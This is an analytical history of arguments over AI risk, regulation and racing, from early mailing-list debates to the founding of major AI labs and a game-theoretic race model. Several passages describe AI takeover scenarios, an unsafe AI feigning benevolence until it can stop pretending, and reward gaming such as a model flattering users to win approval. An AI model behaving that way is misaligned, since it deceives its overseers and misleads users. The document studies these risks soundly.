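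Michael Roy Ames (2002) called this "totally impractical", because people could run such experiments on millions of computers around the world. He argued that nothing makes people less vulnerable than power, and that if the good guys held back from AI, the bad guys would surely take it up. He agreed that a successful experiment could well be disastrous, but said the AI might equally become humanity's most powerful friend, depending on how people built it. He said he would not stop trying.

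Ames treated a request for fewer experiments as a request for none. If each dangerous experiment has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, the chance of disaster within ten years is about 87 per cent with twenty experiments a year and about 39 per cent with five. That is a large improvement, though it is worth much less if people are no safer at the end of the decade than at the start.

Yudkowsky objected, more persuasively, that people would give up the wrong experiments. He wrote on 9 June that efforts to slow things down affect non-profit and university research before commercial research, commercial research before military research, and liberal democracies before rogue states. In the example, the five remaining experiments would have to be four times as dangerous on average to cancel the benefit. That could happen if only secret military projects were left, but it seems unlikely under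 a rule that, like Leitl's, starts with the riskiest experiments.

Much of the exchange concerned ownership. Yudkowsky said that the AI did not have to belong to his institute in any important sense. Leitl replied, "If you make it, it's most assuredly yours." Yudkowsky answered that building an AI is different from stamping one's personality on it. He said the AI would treat its programmers as a sample of humanity with no special standing, and would work out the reasoning behind their moral judgements while leaving out their individual peculiarities. He added that if Leitl turned out to be saner than he was, the AI should listen to Leitl.

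The aim is admirable, but Leitl doubted that anyone could achieve it. He admitted that he had not read the design, and complained that Yudkowsky kept referring people to an unreadable document of more than 800 kilobytes. He did not trust Yudkowsky to build a self-improving AI, and added, "Nor do I trust anybody who goes on two legs with this." Yudkowsky told him to turn the problem over to a Friendly AI, but a human would have to build that first. If the builder made a mistake in the part that separates human morality from their own habits, the AI might not recognize it as a mistake.

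Leitl also made the debate's plainest case for abstention. He said that whether to build such a machine was purely Yudkowsky's personal choice, and told him, "You belief that you don't have that choice is just that: a belief." Leitl treated enforcing a ban as a separate question, but Yudkowsky called it the crux of the entire issue, because without enforcement a ban was only a wish. Both were partly right. Yudkowsky could decline even if no one could enforce a ban, but whether declining would do any good depended on what everyone else did.

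Yudkowsky pressed Leitl for a concrete scenario, and Leitl said he had none. By Yudkowsky's account, Leitl had earlier described one in an online chat. A small group of uploads would hold back from making themselves more intelligent, scan a few million people, spread the stored copies across the solar system, and then stop holding back. Leitl had since called that only a sample. Yudkowsky asked how the world could have enough computing power to upload millions of people without anyone having built an AI on spare computers in a basement.

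Whether delay would lower the risk is the hardest question for the upload-first plan, and Leitl's own estimates make it harder. If an upload needs a thousand times the computing power of an AI, and available computing power doubles every two years, machines that can run an upload arrive about twenty years after machines that can run an AI. Restraint would have to hold for those twenty years, while hardware that could run an AI became cheap enough for almost anyone. Leitl had conceded to Sandberg that breeding an AI might take decades of hard work even with good hardware. If so, a rule that slowed the most serious projects might last long enough. This was his best defence, but he did not use it here. He said only that people could reduce the number of places where a runaway might begin and slow its early growth. Yudkowsky replied that Leitl had not connected this model to anything in the real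 world.

Finney thought they were both too hasty. He wrote that they seemed to agree that AI would make significant progress fairly soon, but that there was little evidence of it. He mentioned the recent publicity about Cyc, a long-running project to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand. He considered the project a massive failure.

Four days later another subscriber, Rafal Smigrodzki, asked why Leitl was so outraged by Yudkowsky's efforts if he thought they were hopeless. Leitl answered that if he believed they had a chance, he would use plastic explosive instead of words. He worried that the ideas might motivate people who were more likely to succeed.

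## 2003 to 2012: regulation, and Yudkowsky's change of mind

Leitl and Yudkowsky had argued on a list where many subscribers doubted that human-grade AI was near. Yudkowsky also ran his own list, SL4, for people who already took the Singularity seriously. The name stood for "shock level four", the top of a scale he devised to rank people by the most extreme future they could discuss calmly. People at level zero were comfortable with the technology they already had. People at level three could contemplate nanotechnology, uploading and human-grade AI, and people at level four could contemplate the Singularity.

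### Starting from the premise

On the Extropians list, anyone who wanted to discuss how to control a self-improving AI soon had to answer Hanson or Finney, who doubted that one would arrive suddenly. SL4 subscribers could go straight to discussing what people should do about it. Yudkowsky defended this approach in December 2004, replying to Justin Corwin, who worked for a small AI company and had written an essay on why investors should fund such work. Yudkowsky told him that anyone who calls an event "most likely" has to plan for it as though it will happen, and should count their doubt once, when deciding how much the plan matters, rather than at every step.

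Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that a hard takeoff is possible. If it is, suppose a careless project has a 90 per cent chance of setting one off, and the resulting AI has a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone. The risk is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 49 per cent. Someone who still doubts a hard takeoff at the last two steps, and so multiplies each 0.9 by 0.6 again, gets 0.6 × 0.54 × 0.54, or about 17 per cent.

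Yudkowsky's arithmetic was right, but his rule gives no way to check whether 60 per cent is the right figure to start with. People who thought it far too high had little reason to join SL4, so the list was useful for working out what would follow from a hard takeoff but poorly suited to judging whether one was likely.

The premise also made regulation look pointless, since no legislature can respond to a takeoff that lasts a few days. In a May 2003 message that Hibbard quoted, Goertzel had written that government regulation and careful peer review could help if people approached true AI gradually, but that the institute's advice was more relevant to a hard takeoff. He expected something in between, which he did not find very reassuring.

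### Hibbard's case for regulation

Goertzel was commenting on a dispute that Bill Hibbard had started on 9 May. Hibbard worked at the University of Wisconsin's Space Science and Engineering Center and had written a book about superintelligent machines. His *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard 2003) attacked the Singularity Institute's design for Friendly AI, mainly because it left out politics. He sent the critique to SL4 and to another list on AGI, and Yudkowsky replied on both just after midnight.

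In 2001 Yudkowsky had been willing to trust the researchers on the leading projects. Hibbard objected that researchers would not make the decisions. Individuals might have the breakthrough ideas, but companies and governments would hire them, buy their work or seize it, as he said the government had done with cryptography research in the 1970s. The most powerful AIs would run on computers costing $5 billion, not $5,000. Companies that owned them would give them the goal of profit, and governments would give them the goal of power. He thought only a broad public movement, acting through elected governments, could make such organizations protect everyone else.

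Hibbard was right about the money. The companies leading the field in 2026 train their models in data centres that cost billions of dollars and do not belong to the researchers. This also helps the case for regulation, because inspectors can find a few enormous buildings much more easily than 20,000 students in dormitories.

On 26 May Hibbard said governments could ban AI, leave it alone or regulate it. He thought a ban was technically impossible, because stopping every outlaw project would mean stopping technological progress everywhere. He said the institute and most SL4 members wanted AI left alone. He thought this was politically impossible, because people would be frightened when they saw machines becoming intelligent and would no more accept unregulated AI than unregulated nuclear power. He also put the chance of an unsafe AI without regulation at close to 100 per cent.

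Hibbard answered the objection that rules would hold back law-abiding projects while outlaws raced ahead. He argued that outlaws would be slower because they would have to hide their computers, network connections and expert designers, while the government could spend on the scale of the Manhattan Project, or well beyond it, on safe AI. Finney had made a similar argument in 2000 about hackers working in secret. Hibbard's argument applies to most outlaws, but not to a foreign government with its own large budget. He called that problem disturbing and could only hope that countries would be cooperating better by then.

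He wanted regulation to begin only after some project achieved a breakthrough. He thought this would leave plenty of time, since a superintelligent machine would need years of experience to learn good judgement, much as people take decades to mature. Training on text has weakened that argument. Language models have learned from the written record of a vast number of lives within months, although their lack of practical experience still limits them.

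### "Name one specific regulation"

Yudkowsky had a standard challenge for people who wanted regulation, and said none of them had yet met it. In a message that Hibbard quoted, he wrote, "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable". They also had to believe that the regulation would improve the chances of a safe Singularity if the government tried to enforce it.

Hibbard replied on 29 May with a draft, warning that he had no practical experience of politics or law enforcement. It covered any machine that could learn and could perform at least a certain number of mathematical operations per second. Such a machine could start with only one goal, human happiness. Experts in human behaviour would train software to measure happiness from people's faces, voices and body language. Leitl had suggested a hardware threshold in 2000 without giving a number. Hibbard guessed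 10¹⁵ operations per second, which he intended to be enough for ordinary programs but too little for a mind much cleverer than a person.

Most of his reply was about enforcement. Under the strict version of the rules, only a government project could build learning machines above the limit. Factories would put a device in every powerful chip to detect when many chips were linked to work on a single problem. The chips would then stop working unless their owner had an inspection certificate. He noted that chips are easy to buy but few factories can make them. The police could also recruit informers, because an ambitious AI project needs many people, some of whom may take bribes or fall out with colleagues. Treaties would extend the rules abroad, with a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to carry out inspections. A looser version would license private projects too, with inspectors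 inside each design team and the burden of proof on the designers. Hibbard thought enforcement would be needed only until a safe AI could take over the job.

He also listed ways the plan could fail. Goertzel's project might reach human level with 10¹¹ operations per second, a ten-thousandth of the limit. Saddam Hussein might buy a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hire some AI designers.

Hibbard's number is now out of date. He expected chips to stop improving at around 10¹² operations per second and thought this was plenty for home use, but a games console launched in 2020 could do about ten times as much. A single one of the chips that AI companies now buy by the hundred thousand can do about 10¹⁵. Any fixed limit would therefore have to be revised regularly. His method of detection has held up much better, because the largest AI projects still need huge numbers of specialized chips, and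 very few factories can make them.

Yudkowsky attacked the goal, arguing that an AI that wanted to see happy faces and hear happy voices could drug everyone, or replace people with smiling "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". Until it was powerful enough to do this, he wrote, it would appear to work perfectly. Hibbard began his answer by saying that an intelligent machine has a model of the world for predicting long-term effects. This is a fair reply about the drug, if the drug makes people miserable later. But a model of the world does not rule out the mannequins, because the AI could accurately predict that they would smile forever.

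The two men were still arguing about this years later. Yudkowsky replaced the mannequins with microscopic smiley faces, and in June Hibbard (2006) protested that software good enough to run a superintelligence would recognize faces better than people do and would not mistake a tiny picture for one. He added that he had moved on from this idea in 2004. Yudkowsky quoted the protest in *Magical Categories* (2008) as an example of a common mistake. He argued that training examples fit many different concepts, so a machine may learn one that its trainers never considered, and that recognizing faces accurately would not help if the AI had learned the wrong goal.

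A mild case occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users excessively. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model learned to win signs of approval, which are easier to measure than whether an answer helped the user.

Yudkowsky had a good argument against writing "human happiness" into law, but he did little to refute the other half of the draft. A government could limit the size of learning machines without specifying their goals, which would give people more time if nobody knew a safe goal. Twenty years later, Yudkowsky himself called for such limits.

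### Who should decide?

Hibbard also thought regulation mattered because people should consent to what would happen to them. Several SL4 members found this naive. On 21 May Samantha Atkins wrote that most Americans believed in demons, could not find Iraq on a map and barely understood simple algebra. Three years earlier she had told Leitl that restricting research without popular support would be dangerous. The two positions are compatible, since someone can want public support without wanting the public to decide, but she does not seem to have expected the public to understand much about what it was supporting.

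Yudkowsky wrote on 29 May that there was "no divine right of democracy" and complained that "Congress is not capable of understanding how little it knows". He thought voters and politicians who felt entitled to decide would lack the humility needed to survive the Singularity.

By his own later account, Yudkowsky had just discovered that he, too, had not understood how little he knew. This weakens his contrast between engineers and Congress. Politicians can't be expected to tell a good design from a bad one, but an official can refuse permission until the designers explain why their machine is safe. This would be most useful when the designers are confident and wrong. But a bad regulator might approve a deadly design and give everyone false confidence in it, which is the danger Yudkowsky emphasized.

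Hibbard raised the subject again before the Singularity Summit, a conference at Stanford in May 2006. In *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, Hibbard (2006) complained that none of the speakers seemed likely to argue for regulating intelligent machines. The same day, in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard (2006) asked whether the institute meant to build AI before anyone else and have it take over the world before governments could react and, if not, how anyone could enforce the institute's design except through government. A design that only one group follows protects nobody from the other groups, unless the resulting AI is powerful enough to stop them. Yudkowsky had proposed such an AI, the Sysop, in 2000.

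### "I'm not ready"

By the time Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard, he had abandoned his plan to build an AI quickly. He explained why in scattered posts and then in two 2008 essays on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with Hanson.

In the 2004 post, Yudkowsky traced the mistake back to arguments with his parents and others, who had told him repeatedly that intelligence has nothing to do with morality. He thought they were wrong about people, and defending the link between intelligence and morality in humans had prepared him to assume it in machines. He had also stopped describing superhuman minds as beyond prediction, which he said he used to do when intelligence was "a sacred mystery" to him. He said he would now start an AI only if he could make a very strong prediction about its effects.

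In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky (2008) reconstructed his 1997 argument for building a superintelligence. If life has no meaning, he had reasoned, every outcome is worth the same, so that possibility cannot count for or against any choice. People should therefore act as though life has a meaning. Humans had failed to find that meaning in 2,500 years, so they needed a superintelligence to find it for them. Anyone who objected that the machine would kill everyone must be claiming either that killing everyone was right or that nothing was right, and if nothing was right, building the machine could not be wrong.

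The opening step is sound, since a possibility that makes all choices equal cannot help anyone choose between them. The step about the superintelligence is flawed, because even if life has a meaning, the machine might not look for it, or might find it and not care. Yudkowsky traced the mistake to a hidden assumption that whatever reasoning could compel any mind to act must be what humans mean by "right". He warned that he was relying on memory and found his old writing too painful to reread. But his December 1996 post arguing that the Powers "will be ethical" has the same flaw, so his account is probably fair.

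Yudkowsky had believed that he had to go ahead with his best ideas, because millions were dying and nanotechnology might come first. In 2008 he thought the main lesson was that no reason for hurrying, however good, makes a bad design work.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dated his change of mind to late 2002. He saw what his 1997 proposals would have done if anyone had carried them out, and compared himself to a man who had intended to build a gun, load it, put it to his own head and pull the trigger. He realized he had to stop and say, "I'm not ready", which was hard in a field where people gained respect by writing code or by asking for money to write it.

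Yudkowsky said he had not really believed until then that failure was possible. Yet in March 2000 he had told den Otter that AI might well wipe everyone out. He explains that he accepted the danger in argument without feeling it. Nobody can check that, but it fits the way he had urged everyone to act on odds that he then admitted inventing.

Yudkowsky had changed his standard for judging plans as well as his estimate. In 2000 he had asked only which plan had the better odds. In 2004 he wrote, "Being the best counts for absolutely nothing; you have to be adequate". Taken literally, this goes too far, because someone who has only bad options should still choose the least bad one. But Yudkowsky had been comparing only plans for going ahead at once, and had left out the option of learning more before anyone built anything. Once he took that option seriously, his own ignorance became a reason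 to wait.

### The rivals were still there

Yudkowsky now believed that only a tiny fraction of the minds people could build would be friendly, so an AI that did not meet exact standards would probably kill everyone. Still, he wrote in 2004 that humanity's survival required someone to build a Friendly AI before someone else "hacks together" a self-improving program. He thought the careless program would be easier to build. He also refused to let colleagues excuse a dangerous plan by pointing out that another group's plan was worse.

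Yudkowsky had considered at least one other route. In a post of 9 December 2002, which a reader quoted back to him in 2008, he said he would like to see organizations try to enhance human intelligence. He offered them his ideas if someone would provide at least $100 million a year and solve the legal problems. He wrote that nobody was paying enough attention and that "Moore's Law goes on ticking".

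Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind two years later, expected the new plan to fail. In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he predicted that solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, and that anyone who worked on it without a concrete design would miss important things. He argued that the institute, a small group attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer methods, was unlikely to be first and therefore unlikely to affect the future. Another reader replied that in that case everyone was doomed. Yudkowsky answered that he could not see what the problem required until he stopped paying attention to his rivals and the time pressure.

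Carl Shulman, who later worked with the institute, argued more carefully that cutting precautions because a rival is even more reckless is not always wrong, though people tend to reason this way when it suits them. Suppose a rival's AI has a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone. If a project hurries, its own AI has a 60 per cent chance of doing so, and the project has an even chance of finishing first, so the total risk is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 75 per cent. Extra care cuts the risk from the project's AI to 40 per cent, but also cuts its chance of finishing first to 30 per cent. The total is then 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.9, still 75 per cent, so the extra care does not reduce the total risk.

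Yudkowsky's realization changes the result, because he had come to think that his own hurried project would have been about as deadly as anyone else's. If hurrying carries a 90 per cent risk whoever does it, the total risk is 90 per cent for hurrying and still 75 per cent for taking care. Someone who believes this should slow down, regardless of what rivals are doing.

But 63 of those 75 percentage points come from the rivals. If an agreement or a law halved their chance of finishing first, from 70 per cent to 35, the total would fall to about 58 per cent. Yudkowsky's change of mind removed his old reason for speed and made Leitl's case for slowing everyone down much stronger. He did not accept that case, because he still believed nobody could slow the others.

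### The institute on treaties

The Singularity Institute stated this belief in its strategy papers. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) dealt with Joy's call for global restrictions in two or three sentences. They argued that a well-designed AI could help cure diseases and prevent nuclear war, and that these prospects, together with the competitive advantage AI would bring, would make a restrictive global treaty difficult to enforce. The institute therefore concentrated on promoting Friendly AI.

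Yudkowsky had given a fuller reason in his chapter in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He classified strategies by how many people had to cooperate. He called a plan unworkable if a single person or small group could ruin it by refusing. Plans that needed a majority sometimes succeeded, he wrote, but they took decades and a lot of luck. He thought the most plausible plans usually needed only one group with enough talent and money, because raising a hundred million dollars was much easier than changing world politics.

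This is a sensible comparison of what each plan requires, but it leaves out the chance that the less demanding plan will work. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that a self-improving AI might have to make a million changes to its own code, one after another, without a catastrophic one. If each change had a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, the AI would have about a 37 per cent chance of getting through them all. They hoped to do better by giving the AI goals that it would want to preserve, but they did not yet know how. They had shown that a treaty would be difficult, but not that it would be more difficult than Friendly AI.

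They also warned that an unsafe AI might imitate a benevolent one until it was powerful enough to stop pretending. A government that broke a ban to get AI's benefits might therefore gain nothing, though it would still be tempted if it did not know this. The same is true of the cheats in Vinge's argument against bans. Convincing governments of the danger would reduce the temptation, and the institute was one of the few organizations trying to explain that danger.

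Later in the paper, the institute was less dismissive. It proposed research on methods of international cooperation and on ways to avoid an arms race that the side most willing to sacrifice safety for speed might win. It also proposed research on uploading, or "stable brain emulations", as one possible route to safe AI. Leitl had wanted uploads before AI for years, but the institute did not ask anyone to hold AI back until uploads were ready.

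### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Goertzel had worked with the institute and knew its arguments well. It had helped pay for OpenCog, his open-source AI project, in 2008, and he held the title of Director of Research there for a time. In 2010, readers of his blog told him they hoped OpenCog would fail so that he would not kill everybody. One compared going ahead without complete certainty to committing the Holocaust.

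Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, gave the name "Scary Idea" to the claim that building advanced AI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race. He said he had never found a clear argument for it, so he put one together from what the institute's supporters had told him:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
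2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values would soon drift away from them.
3. Once an AI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people could not stop it.
4. Unless the AI was provably friendly at the start, the result would probably not respect humans' right to exist.

He thought the claim about random minds was plausible, but saw no good argument for the rest. He wrote that human values were not fragile, because they had changed constantly and survived. He expected no hard takeoff until a machine had obviously matched a very intelligent person, and fairly gradual progress up to that point. In his view, showing that a disaster was possible did not show that it was likely. He worried more about nasty people misusing early AIs, as he had in 2000.

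His argument about values does not address what his opponents feared. Human values have changed, but always in human brains, whose needs and emotions stay much the same from one generation to the next. Those changes are little evidence of what a very different kind of mind would do with human values. His argument about timing was stronger. AI has become more capable in steps that the public could watch, and researchers have been able to study each model before the next one arrived. A hard takeoff could still happen, but this gradual progress has already given people more warning than Yudkowsky expected.

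Goertzel also doubted that a provably safe AI was possible. A proof would depend on physics, which scientists revise, and on a precise definition of friendliness, which nobody had. He suspected that any powerful mind running on a realistic computer would be somewhat unpredictable. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the institute, however, accepted that nobody could prove what would happen in the world, and hoped only for strong guarantees about what the AI was trying to do. Goertzel's point about definitions still applies, because a guarantee that an AI will pursue a goal is of little use if the goal is badly defined.

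He wanted people to build artificial toddlers, robot butlers and helpers for scientists, study how they behaved, and develop a theory of machine ethics from the results. Humanity would then decide together what to do next, which might include pausing. Yet later in the essay he wrote that the human race would not voluntarily halt technological progress, which, if true, would rule out a pause. He also turned his critics' charge against them, saying that people who avoided building beneficial AI over speculative fears were killing his grandmother, since AI could help cure disease. Yudkowsky had used much the same argument against den Otter.

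Goertzel and the institute stayed on speaking terms. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) began with what the two had in common. Muehlhauser, by then the institute's director, thought they agreed that involuntary death was bad, that technology could prevent it, and that humanity was on a risky course.

### The AI Nanny

The 2010 essay mentioned in passing that people might build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over the human race. Goertzel developed the idea in 2011 and in a 2012 article for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. The philosopher David Chalmers had suggested that if the Singularity did not happen within a few centuries, the most likely reason would be that people or machines had chosen not to bring it about. Goertzel described one way this could happen. People would build an AI only slightly more intelligent than themselves, connect it to surveillance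 systems worldwide, give it control of a large force of robots, and have it prevent the development of technologies that threatened its work. It would stop the Singularity permanently or delay it until people understood how to make it go well.

In his design, the Nanny would be strongly inhibited from changing its own goals, quickly making itself more intelligent, or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it. It would also have to hand over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

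Den Otter had told Yudkowsky in 2000 that he would accept a temporary Sysop as a last resort, and the Nanny is close to that. It is also a prohibition enforced by a machine. It avoids Goertzel's problem of getting the whole human race to halt voluntarily, because only its builders have to agree. But that means a small group could impose surveillance on the rest of the world, and the rule about majority opinion would protect people only if the machine judged their opinion correctly.

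The Nanny is a more cautious design than a seed AI, since a machine that does not rewrite itself is easier to predict. Its builders would still have to make its goals reliable before giving it that much power, which is most of the problem the institute was working on. And if a hard takeoff can begin at or below human level, as Yudkowsky believed, trying to build the Nanny might set one off. The plan makes most sense if people can control an AI slightly cleverer than themselves but not a much cleverer one. Even then, Goertzel's plan to delay the Singularity would require building the Nanny before anyone else built something more powerful.

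## Since 2010: laboratories founded by people who feared AI

While Goertzel was imagining a machine that would hold everyone else back, his former employee Shane Legg was already helping to run DeepMind, which Legg had co-founded in London in 2010 to build human-grade AI. OpenAI followed in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. All three had founders who thought that human-grade AI might be catastrophic. Like Yudkowsky in 2000, they expected someone to build it anyway, but unlike him they could raise the money to build it themselves. Each company then became a rival that the next founders worried about.

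### Shane Legg and DeepMind

Legg, a New Zealander, had worked at Goertzel's start-up WebMind, according to the encyclopedia article *Shane Legg*. He finished his doctoral thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence", in 2008. That autumn, while arguing with Yudkowsky in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he drew a practical conclusion from his doubts about Friendly AI.

In a message that another reader quoted, Legg wrote that if somebody was going to switch on a superintelligent machine, he would prefer one that would "only probably kill us" to one whose makers had never considered safety, which almost certainly would. He advised people to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI", since that was likely to be the one that mattered. Yudkowsky wanted to solve the problem before anyone built anything, whereas Legg would settle for as much safety as people could manage in time.

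Another reader answered that there was no point in reaching human-grade AI faster with a plan that nobody knew to be good. Legg's preference is still reasonable if a reckless rival is about to finish. But no rival was close in 2008, and a new project that is a little safer than the others can make things worse if it brings human-grade AI sooner or makes the others hurry.

*Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes a talk that Legg gave to about fifty people at a London transhumanist meeting. Legg expected that by the early 2020s, desktop computers would perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Researchers would have powerful algorithms based on layered neural networks, and would understand fairly well how the brain learns from rewards. Many groups would be working on brain-like designs, and the most promising would get access to supercomputers a thousand times faster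 than desktops, but there would be no practical theory of Friendly AI.

Much of this came true. Neural networks now dominate the field, a supercomputer of the size he described appeared in 2022, and there is still no agreed method for making a superhuman machine safe. He was less accurate about the brain, since today's language models owe more to huge amounts of text than to neuroscience.

Wood could think of two responses: moving researchers into Friendly AI and hoping for more time. He thought the first would be very hard, because the researchers worked independently in many countries, and the second would be reckless. He did not consider asking the groups to wait. Within about a year Legg had helped start another such group. The talk explains why he expected a race, but it gives no reason for joining one.

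He was still worried after he joined. In a 2011 interview with the website LessWrong, recalled in NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, he called AI his number one risk for the century and guessed that the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI might be 5 per cent or might be 50. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and from then on the safety of any AI that Legg's team built depended partly on Google. Hibbard had warned in 2003 that companies would hire the researchers or buy their work.

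### Tallinn, Amodei and the bomb

In May 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, phoned Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, to discuss whether the Singularity Institute's work was useful. Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic ten years later, was also on the call. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published an edited transcript and the emails that followed.

Tallinn put the chance that people would die in an AI disaster in double digits, and compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei said there might be no bomb, or it might look very different from what people expected, and the actions people associated with defusing it might be "the ones most likely to set off the bomb". He was questioning a small charity that wrote papers, but his objection applies more strongly to a company that builds powerful AI in order to make it safe.

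Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work like Google Maps, which suggests a route but does not drive the car. He saw little reason for its owners to let it act or rewrite itself. Tallinn expected that if several groups each had such a program, they would face enormous pressure to make it as powerful as possible, make it wait less for humans, and sabotage the others. Karnofsky agreed, especially about sabotage, but thought the first reckless owner would probably win, and that a week's head start would be plenty. Developers have since done much of what Tallinn feared, and now sell programs that act for their users without waiting for approval at every step.

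The 2011 call was about a charity, and nobody on it proposed founding a company. Tallinn said that the world needed many more safety-conscious research groups, commercial or not, and that he knew of between two and five. Anthropic named him as the lead investor when it announced its first funding round in 2021.

Amodei, Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, Karnofsky and the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt met in October 2013 to argue about strategy. The Singularity Institute, by then called MIRI, published the transcript (MIRI 2014). Amodei thought Google might build a vision system as good as a person's within ten or twenty years, and that nobody would understand its inner workings because it would have learned them from data. He doubted that an AI with such parts would necessarily be dangerous.

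Yudkowsky was fairly comfortable with a part of an AI that learned to recognize things, but much more nervous about one that learned how to act, especially if it could act on the AI's own code. He doubted that anyone could add friendliness to a large system built without it. Steinhardt thought that the more technical safety work researchers did, the later in a project they could apply it.

Yudkowsky's argument implies that companies should study the safety of powerful systems before training them. Anthropic's case for existing depends on something close to Steinhardt's view, which implies that somebody has to do research on the kind of systems people are actually building.

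### Altman's question to Musk

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the message, which became public through a lawsuit.

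This is Vinge's 1993 argument with a named competitor. In the longer text in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Altman went on to suggest a "Manhattan Project for AI". It would recruit many of the fifty or so best researchers and pay them as a start-up would, but the technology would belong to the world through a non-profit.

In his message, Altman asked whether people could stop AI, which is harder than delaying it. He was concerned about who would own AI once it was built, and by then Google owned DeepMind. He did not ask how much sooner AI would arrive if he started another large project, or claim that his project would be safer than Google's.

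DeepMind alarmed Musk more than it alarmed Altman. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes emails in which Musk feared DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two other founders of OpenAI, noted his concern that Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". In the same message they objected to giving Musk enough control to become a dictator himself. Yudkowsky and den Otter had reached the same impasse in 1999 over who should be the first upload.

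Brockman hoped that OpenAI would enter the field "as a neutral group" and turn the conversation towards humanity winning, according to a comment on *OpenAI Email Archives*. But OpenAI became another competitor because it needed to hire from the same small pool of researchers as everyone else. Altman soon heard that DeepMind was about to make massive counteroffers to OpenAI's staff to "try to kill it".

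The founders also had to decide when to ask for regulation. In June 2015 Altman suggested holding back a letter on the subject until the laboratory was under way, then releasing it with a message that the work had made him think about what constraints the world needed for safety. Musk replied "Agree on all", as Internal Tech Emails shows. People may well take a warning from a working laboratory more seriously, but a company that already depends on the research has more to lose from strict rules and is less likely to ask for them.

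OpenAI began as a non-profit, though Musk suggested in November 2015 that an ordinary company with a non-profit beside it would probably be better. OpenAI says it later realized it would have to change its structure to attract the necessary capital. In its 2018 charter, it promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to human-grade AI before OpenAI did, and to help that project instead, but so far it has continued to compete.

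### Anthropic's bet

Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016, left in 2020, and founded Anthropic with several former colleagues the following year. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) argued that the most serious safety problems might appear only in very capable systems and that some methods for making AI safe work only on large models, so researchers working on these problems needed access to the most advanced models. In the constitution it wrote for its model Claude, Anthropic calls its strategy a bet, reasoning that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave the field to others.

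The argument about research depends on the argument about inevitability, because if nobody built very capable systems, there would be no dangers from them to study. Even if others are certain to build such systems, safety researchers might study them without running a competing company, for instance under an agreement or a law that gave outsiders access. A company that owns its models can study them without asking permission, but it has to earn the money to train them.

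Anthropic held back once. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and set off a commercial rush. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed. Its restraint may have delayed the rush by some months but could not prevent it.

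### A model of the race

The founders assumed that adding a careful competitor would make the race safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) used a mathematical model of a race and found that an extra team usually makes it more dangerous. Shulman had raised the problem in a 2008 comment on Yudkowsky's essay. The paper thanks Anders Sandberg, the former Extropian, for helpful discussions.

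In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. If the winner chose 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30 per cent, however careful the losers were.

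A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 minus its enmity. With an enmity of 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, the maximum skill is 1, and neither team knows its own skill or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and there is never a disaster. But a team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by one percentage point. That is worth 0.01 to the team, while the added risk of disaster lowers its expected payoff by only 0.005, because the risk matters only in the half of cases in which it wins. Both teams therefore cut their safety until it reaches 0.5, where the gain and loss from a further cut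 are equal and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

As a result, each team's chance of a successful AI falls to one in four, half of what it was under complete safety. Both would gain from a binding agreement not to cut safety, but a promise by only one would give the other a better chance of winning.

The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster when the maximum skill is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
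|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

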